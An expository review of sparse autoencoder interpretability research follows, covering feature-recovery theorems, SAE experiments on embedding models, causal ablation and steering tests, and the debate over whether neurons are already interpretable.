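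Their first theorem assumes that every set of K features occurs together and that the strengths vary freely. It compares the atomic dictionary with any rival that reproduces every activation exactly and has the same isometry property:

- No rival, whatever its size, can limit itself to fewer than K active latents.
- A rival with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.
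- A rival with exactly M latents and at most K active is the atomic dictionary in a different order.

If a network had a million features with at most 100 active at once, a dictionary with even one latent fewer than a million would sometimes need 200 active at once. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies only to alternative dictionaries of the same size.

The theorem is compatible with the example of the blue square because the two rest on different assumptions. In the example, nine latents represent each input with one active latent, while the true features need two. One direction can replace "blue" and "square" if they always fire with equal strength. But if their strengths are 0.9 and 0.4 on one input and 0.4 and 0.9 on another, no single direction can reproduce both activations. The theorem also requires every combination of features to occur, whereas the colours in the example never occur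 together. Whether composite latents can replace the true features in a real network therefore depends partly on how independently the features' strengths vary.

Real SAEs are usually too small to include every feature and don't reconstruct activations exactly. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p be the share of inputs on which a feature fires, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m-th. An SAE with m latents recovers the feature if

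p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers a longer and longer list of features, starting with the most common. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, that its error is close to the best possible, and that each feature sometimes fires without any given other. An earlier version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, presents the idea as a "stability principle".

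Peng and colleagues give the example of a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would describe this view, but to describe a tree alone, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say both. "Tree" and "sidewalk" are better because they are also only two words, and the person can describe a lone tree with just one of them.

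The argument depends on the vocabulary being small. With room for three words, the person could have "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", and describe every view in one word. An incentive to use fewer words favors adding "sidewalktree", just as an incentive to use fewer latents produces a latent for blue squares. In Peng and colleagues' theory, an SAE may use up to K latents and gains nothing by using fewer, because the loss measures only reconstruction error.

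The theory also covers hierarchies. In the animal and elephant example, both features always fired with strength 1, so a latent for "animals other than elephants" could work. But if "elephant" sometimes fires more strongly than "animal", a dictionary with one latent for "animal" and another for "animal plus elephant" would need to give the first a negative strength, which isn't allowed. Peng and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include freely varying strengths, a large enough SAE recovers latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child. The directions of the children remain partly undetermined.

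Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and the proofs have passed checks in Lean. The guarantees are weak, however. If the features' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the number of features an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size, so an SAE with 32 times as many latents is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorems guarantee.

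### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that larger SAEs will have many of the same latents as smaller ones, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that large SAEs will have latents for both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for use in search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, repeatedly doubling the size from 512 latents to 131,072. They increased the number of active latents with size, from 32 to 128.

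In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 under one-to-one pairing. Retraining alone accounts for some of the missing matches, since two Gemini SAEs of this size with different seeds shared only 87% of their latents. For Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents, 48% of latents persisted in the larger SAEs and 54% matched between seeds. Changing the size therefore reduced agreement only somewhat more than changing the seed did. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, although this relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

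A threshold of 0.7 lets some composite latents pass. If a latent for blue squares combines perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions equally, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. If an SAE with six latents learned the true colours and shapes, and one with nine learned only their combinations, one-to-one pairing could match all six. Persistence would then be 100%, even though the larger SAE had no separate latent for any true feature.

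Peng and colleagues' other comparison is better evidence because it uses firing patterns. If the colours and shapes are equally common and independent, "blue" and "blue square" fire with a correlation of only 0.5. With a minimum correlation of 0.7, 60% of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted, so composites of this kind don't explain most of the agreement. In simulated data that satisfied the postulate, about 95% persisted at a stricter threshold of 0.8, so the real embeddings fit the theory less well.

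To test agreement across data, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. One mixture contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another contained only the rest. Between 26% and 59% of SAE latents matched across mixtures. For directions from principal component analysis (PCA), the share was usually about 1% and at most 15%. These comparisons include some with the full mixture, which contains all the data in the smaller ones.

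### General concepts that vanish and return

For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used labels for the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They found the single latent that best detected each label and tested it on separate examples. At every level of each hierarchy, detection was best on average in one of the two largest SAEs. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, which could explain part of the improvement. The SAEs also failed to detect a city's continent reliably unless the text asked which continent the city was in.

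As the SAE grew, some general concepts became harder to detect and then easier again. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" fired on three groups of those words.

| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents fired on each group, and each latent's direction mixed the general "a" direction with a more specific one. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In their account, a small SAE has one molecule for the whole family, a medium SAE has one for each parent-child pair, and a large SAE separates the parent from its children.

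Peng and colleagues suggest, however, that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents rather than from dictionary size. When they allowed 128 active latents at every size, the dip disappeared.

Some independent evidence suggests that a middle range of dictionary sizes is difficult. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests on synthetic data whether an input with several features activates the same latents as those features do separately. This match failed most often at intermediate sizes, around 200 latents, and held again in larger SAEs. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), which develops a separate theory of atomic features, reports that SAEs recover these features reliably only above a critical size.

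### Do the findings conflict?

The titles and conclusions of the two papers seem incompatible, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Inner layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | Final output of two embedding models |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 at every size | 32 in the smallest SAEs, 128 in the largest |
| Question | How many of a larger SAE's latents are new? | How many of a smaller SAE's latents persist? |
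| Similarity threshold | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma | 0.7 |
| Pairing | Closest latent | One to one |

Many of a larger SAE's latents can be new even when most of a smaller SAE's latents persist in it. For example, if a larger SAE kept all 768 latents of a smaller one and added 768 unrelated ones, half of its latents would be new and all of the old ones would persist. Both papers therefore support the view that small SAEs are incomplete. Peng and colleagues don't show that their largest SAEs are complete. The latents that persist from the 32,768-latent Gemini SAE would account for only 12% of the largest dictionary, and there is no larger SAE in which to look for the rest.

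Dictionaries of different sizes agree even less about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a large SAE from parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fires on the word "transform" and on questions about the Autobots, characters in the *Transformers* franchise. They rebuilt its direction from 17 latents in their largest SAE, including separate ones for the word, the franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. Since decomposition can work in either direction, it can't show by itself which dictionary's latents are basic.

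Peng and colleagues argue that large SAEs learn composite latents because too few latents can be active at once. This fits Leask and colleagues' SAEs, whose L0 stayed near 43 as they grew. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is about 200. If that is roughly right, the meta-SAE results show what SAEs learn when L0 is too low, but not what they would learn at a better setting. Peng and colleagues' conclusion is also limited, because they tested different networks and changed the number of active latents along with the SAE size.

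But allowing more active latents may not always prevent splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on a small network whose task had a known limit on the number of meaningful features. With a moderate L1 penalty, the number of features that SAEs found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept rising. Too much or too little pressure towards sparsity may therefore produce extra latents.

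The form of the sparsity rule could matter more than its strength. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty and no limits on its encoder. In the best dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does, so "base64" and "digits in base64" can't both have a latent. As the dictionary grows, it keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction in the activations has its own latent, so by this analysis parent features would never return.

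Dorrell's result is compatible with the recovery principle because the two theories describe different training objectives. Merging a parent with its child always lowers an L1 penalty, but it has no such benefit in a TopK SAE with enough active latents. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Peng and colleagues used TopK. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, and training both kinds of SAE on the same activations could test that. Splitting is also weak evidence about the network because, as Dorrell argues, an SAE with an L1 penalty would split a hierarchy even if the network represented it perfectly.

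### Structure in the text

Agreement across sizes and datasets could also come from the texts themselves. The embeddings come from questions, answers and encyclopedia passages, which fall into topics such as cheese and jazz. Any method that describes each text with a few parts might find these topics, whether or not the network has a basic unit for each one. The largest Gemini SAE has a latent for a stock sentence that begins "Calorie breakdown", and another for the footnote saying that daily values assume a 2,000-calorie diet. Repeated phrases like these could easily produce latents that persist across sizes.

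Peng and colleagues argue that the low PCA scores are evidence that similar data doesn't fully explain the agreement. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because it can give different directions even for very similar datasets. When several directions account for nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into quite different ones.

A second sparse method would be a fairer comparison. Peng and colleagues ran k-means, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster, but they compared only how common the clusters and latents were. The clusters became smaller as their number increased, whereas larger SAEs kept many broad latents. Some of this difference is automatic, because dividing the same texts among more clusters makes the average cluster smaller. Matching the cluster centres across sizes and datasets would show whether they recur as often as the SAEs'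 latents do.

Dorrell's results suggest that SAEs are partly tailored to their training data. SAEs met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training dataset, but increasingly failed them on datasets less similar to it. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that some latents are shared across datasets, because the conditions also depend on how often latents fire together.

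The SAEs trained on the two embedding models also have some matching latents. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the Nemotron SAE, and 27,000 had a correlation of at least 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that different networks may be learning parts of one shared set of atomic features. But we would also expect matches if both networks preserved the topics of the texts they encode.

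Training seems to matter, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer recurring latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. But this doesn't show whether the trained network uses a separate unit for each topic, because it could preserve topics better than a random network without doing so. An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layers could use its features. Peng and colleagues propose testing the theory next on the inner activations of language models, where researchers can change a feature and see how the rest of the network responds.

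## Causal tests, and doubts that features are sparse linear directions

A latent can recur across sizes, datasets and networks without any of those networks using it. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and measure the effect on the output.

### Switching one latent off or on

In ablation, researchers set one latent to zero on inputs where it normally fires. In steering, they set it to a chosen value, usually on inputs where it is silent. If z is the original code and z′ the edited one, the activation to put back into the network is

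x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

This changes only what the edited latent contributes. Inserting the edited reconstruction instead would also discard everything the SAE failed to capture, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the measured effect would then mix the two changes. For example, if reconstruction alone raises the prediction loss by 0.5 and the ablation adds 0.02, a comparison with the untouched network shows an increase of 0.52, of which only 0.02 is due to the latent.

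Editing a latent gives evidence that the network uses it for a concept if the edit has the effect expected for that concept, leaves unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged, and does more than a random edit of the same size. Suppose ablating an Arabic latent raises the loss by 0.30 on Arabic text and by 0.01 on other text, while subtracting random vectors of equal length raises the Arabic loss by 0.02. This latent meets all three criteria. If the random vectors raised the Arabic loss by 0.25 instead, most of the effect would come from the size of the edit. A stricter comparison uses the directions of other latents that fire on the same text, because a network may be insensitive to most random directions.

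Ablation tests whether the network depends on the latent's contribution, and steering tests whether adding the latent's direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering is most informative at strengths the latent reaches naturally, since stronger steering can create activations that don't normally occur in the network.

A failed ablation doesn't prove that a latent is unused, because the network may carry the same information by another route. A successful edit can also mislead, as in a counterexample by Makelov and others that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. In a two-coordinate version, the first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 on every natural input. A latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) fires exactly when the concept is present. Ablating it on the activation (1, 0) subtracts (0.5,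 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved, even though the network never used the concept. Editing each coordinate separately would expose the problem, but in a real network nobody knows in advance how to split the direction.

### An audit of matched latents

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) applied both interventions to a toy network with known features. The network, built like those of Elhage and colleagues, compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstructs them. It dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Each feature fires on 5% of inputs, so on average about one of the 22 is active per input. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and audited two of them, a good one with four active latents per input and a deliberately weak one with 13.

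For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, ignoring its sign, and then ablated that latent on inputs that contained only that feature. Specificity is the drop in the feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. A specificity near 1 means the ablation affected the feature's output about as much as the others. The median was 169 for the good SAE and zero for the weak one. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.66, so closer matches usually had more specific effects, but there were large exceptions.

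In the weak SAE, ablating the matched latent had no effect for 17 of the 22 features, because the latent never fired on any of 500 inputs containing its feature. Computing F1 scores would have been enough to detect this without any intervention, since these latents have zero recall.

The abstract overstates this result by describing the 17 cases as 77% of the features that pass a standard similarity threshold of 0.90. The weak SAE had only about two features above the threshold, and Bal names just one of the 17 as exceeding it, at 0.92. Most of the others were poor geometric matches. The good SAE provides better evidence against relying on geometry, since two of its 22 matched latents never fired for their features despite similarities above 0.9999.

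A second run, with stricter control over randomness in training, showed how this can happen. Features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, and the same latent was the closest match for both. It fired whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because these latents can't take negative values. Forcing it to a negative value still raised feature 8's output, with a specificity of 310. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature yet effective for steering it. However, Bal tested only the closest of the SAE's 128 latents, so another may have fired for feature 8. Accounting for the sign of the similarity would have ruled out the false match.

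One clear case shows that a latent with a near-perfect direction can still fire incorrectly, but the percentages are weak evidence about other SAEs. In the second run, the weak SAE had 18 features above the threshold instead of about two, and only three of their latents never fired, so the figure of 17 out of 22 describes one training run. Exactly opposite features are also more likely in eight dimensions than in a layer with thousands, where there is more room to keep directions apart.

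Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Bal estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the two average activations. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents never fired. The median specificity for ablation was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so seven cases are too few to tell whether the effects were specific. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something those concepts share, or the estimated directions may be poor.

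### Features that need more than one direction

Testing latents one at a time assumes that each concept has its own direction. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a broader version of this assumption, that a large enough catalogue of interpretable linear features would completely describe a network.

The best-known difficulty comes from concepts with a cyclical order. In 2025, Engels and others reported that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. One could call this seven features whose directions share a plane, or one two-dimensional feature whose angle gives the day. The second description is better if the network computes with the angle, for example by advancing it two steps to find the day after tomorrow. Ablating a "Tuesday" latent could show that the network relies on Tuesday's direction, but not whether it computes with the angle.

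If only the seven days of the week occur, each at a fixed strength, an SAE with seven latents can reconstruct them perfectly by activating one latent for each day. Every latent would have an accurate description, and separate training runs could find exactly the same latents, but you couldn't tell from any of these scores that the days form a circle.

Continuous concepts cause a different problem. Bhalla and others (2026) study concept manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. An SAE can tile such a shape with many latents, each covering a small part. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, as they might be for the time of year, and an SAE has evenly spaced latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Four latents explain 82% of the variance, seven explain 94%, 14 explain 98% and 28 explain 99.6%. Each latent has a simple description, such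 as "early March", but there is no correct number of latents. Adding more only divides the same circle more finely, although it looks like feature splitting.

Rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two runs can learn completely different latents even though both cover the same circle. An SAE that allows negative values could reconstruct the circle exactly with two perpendicular latents, but rotating the pair within the circle's plane would work just as well, so the data determine only the plane.

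One-to-one matching, counts of missing or duplicate features, and latent-by-latent agreement between runs therefore fail here, because they treat the individual latent as the unit. Researchers can still compare the planes or larger subspaces that groups of latents span. Such subspaces could explain some of the reproducible ones that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Reconstruction error still shows whether the SAE has captured the circle at all. Causal tests also still work if researchers edit the whole plane or move the activation around the circle instead of switching off one latent.

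### When related features point in similar directions

A circle in the activations doesn't prove that a network has a two-dimensional feature, because separately defined features can also form one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Each of their inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of Wikipedia text, with every word, such as "December" or "Christmas", as its own on-off feature. An autoencoder compressed these inputs into fewer dimensions and tried to recover the words. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they usually appeared with. Principal component analysis of the month entries in the original data also gave a circle, so the shape came from which words occur together.

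In the usual account of superposition, overlap between features is noise, and a network does best to keep their directions apart. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can help when features are correlated. Their autoencoder computes its output for feature i as

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where w is a feature's direction, f is its value, b is a bias and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose the squared length of the "Christmas" direction is 0.6 and its dot product with "December" is 0.4. Ignoring the bias and other words, the output for "Christmas" is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when both words are present, which is exactly right. If only "December" is present, the output is wrongly 0.4, and a negative bias can reduce that error at some cost to the correct reading.

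This arrangement needs smaller weights than keeping every feature at length 1 and filtering out the interference. With 10,000 features, filtering gives the directions a total squared length of about 10,000, while the best linear compression into 1,000 dimensions has a total of 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlap between correlated features. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. With 12 artificial features and more than enough dimensions, the directions instead became perpendicular.

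These results undermine criteria that treat overlap as an error. Zhang and Wang's redundancy score and Nelson and colleagues' overlap penalty could both penalise an SAE for correctly recovering two related months. Choosing L0 by minimising overlap between latents is also less reliable. If the months lay entirely in a plane, neighbouring months would be 30° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so at a threshold of 0.7, "January" in one run and "February" in another could count as the same latent.

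The matching score remains valid when researchers know the true directions, but a synthetic benchmark that draws directions at random may be a poor model of networks with such clusters. F1 still distinguishes "January" from "February" because they fire on different inputs. Ablation still works if researchers change what they count as a side effect. If "December" helps to represent "Christmas", removing "December" should also weaken "Christmas", and that would reflect how the network is organised rather than a fault in the SAE.

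### The case for studying neurons directly

A more radical objection is that much of the search for hidden directions was unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are already interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

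Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says Cammarata now explains this neuron as detecting a V shape common to both. Cammarata also re-examined an early example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and found that nothing later in the network used that combination. Changing InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

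Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds differently when positive and negative counts as two. Many apparent mixtures seem to grow from a single concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

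A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had only one computational role, or one far more important than the rest. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

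The simulation result matters more than the accuracy because it shows the description captures something the network depends on. Random text is an easy comparison, and Heap and colleagues found that even latents from untrained networks can have predictable descriptions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

There is also support from outside Goodfire, in work that Shone and Dunlap did through a fellowship at Anthropic. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, but in each case it adds "John", the name they share. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis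 for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections to the neuron hypothesis

A neuron can have a clear role without being a convenient unit of explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a good description, nobody could read that many to explain one prediction. The paper also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active, and that including it raises the share to about 18%. These measurements count against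 the claim of sparsity but don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that descriptions also need testing on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model must learn within the prompt. A neuron that seems to do one thing on ordinary text might do another on these inputs, where safety researchers most need reliable explanations.

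Other researchers doubt how much the essay changes. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to the news summary, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update for interpretability as a whole. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to want independent replication but not evidence that the results are wrong. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

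The hypothesis also covers only the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which compute new information and add it to the residual stream, a shared vector that later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, which has no individual neurons to interpret, so clear MLP neurons would not make those SAEs unnecessary.

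If each MLP neuron really is a basic unit, researchers would have a reference dictionary for SAEs trained on those neurons, with one direction per neuron. They could measure how well an SAE's latents match it without labels or synthetic data. Good reconstruction and clear descriptions would no longer favour an SAE over the neurons, because the neurons already contain the full activation and have clear descriptions of their own. Agreement between runs wouldn't favour the SAE either, since two SAEs could divide one neuron's role into the same smaller parts. Causal tests would still be useful, because researchers could ablate equal-sized contributions from latents and neurons and compare how specifically each edit changes the network's behaviour.
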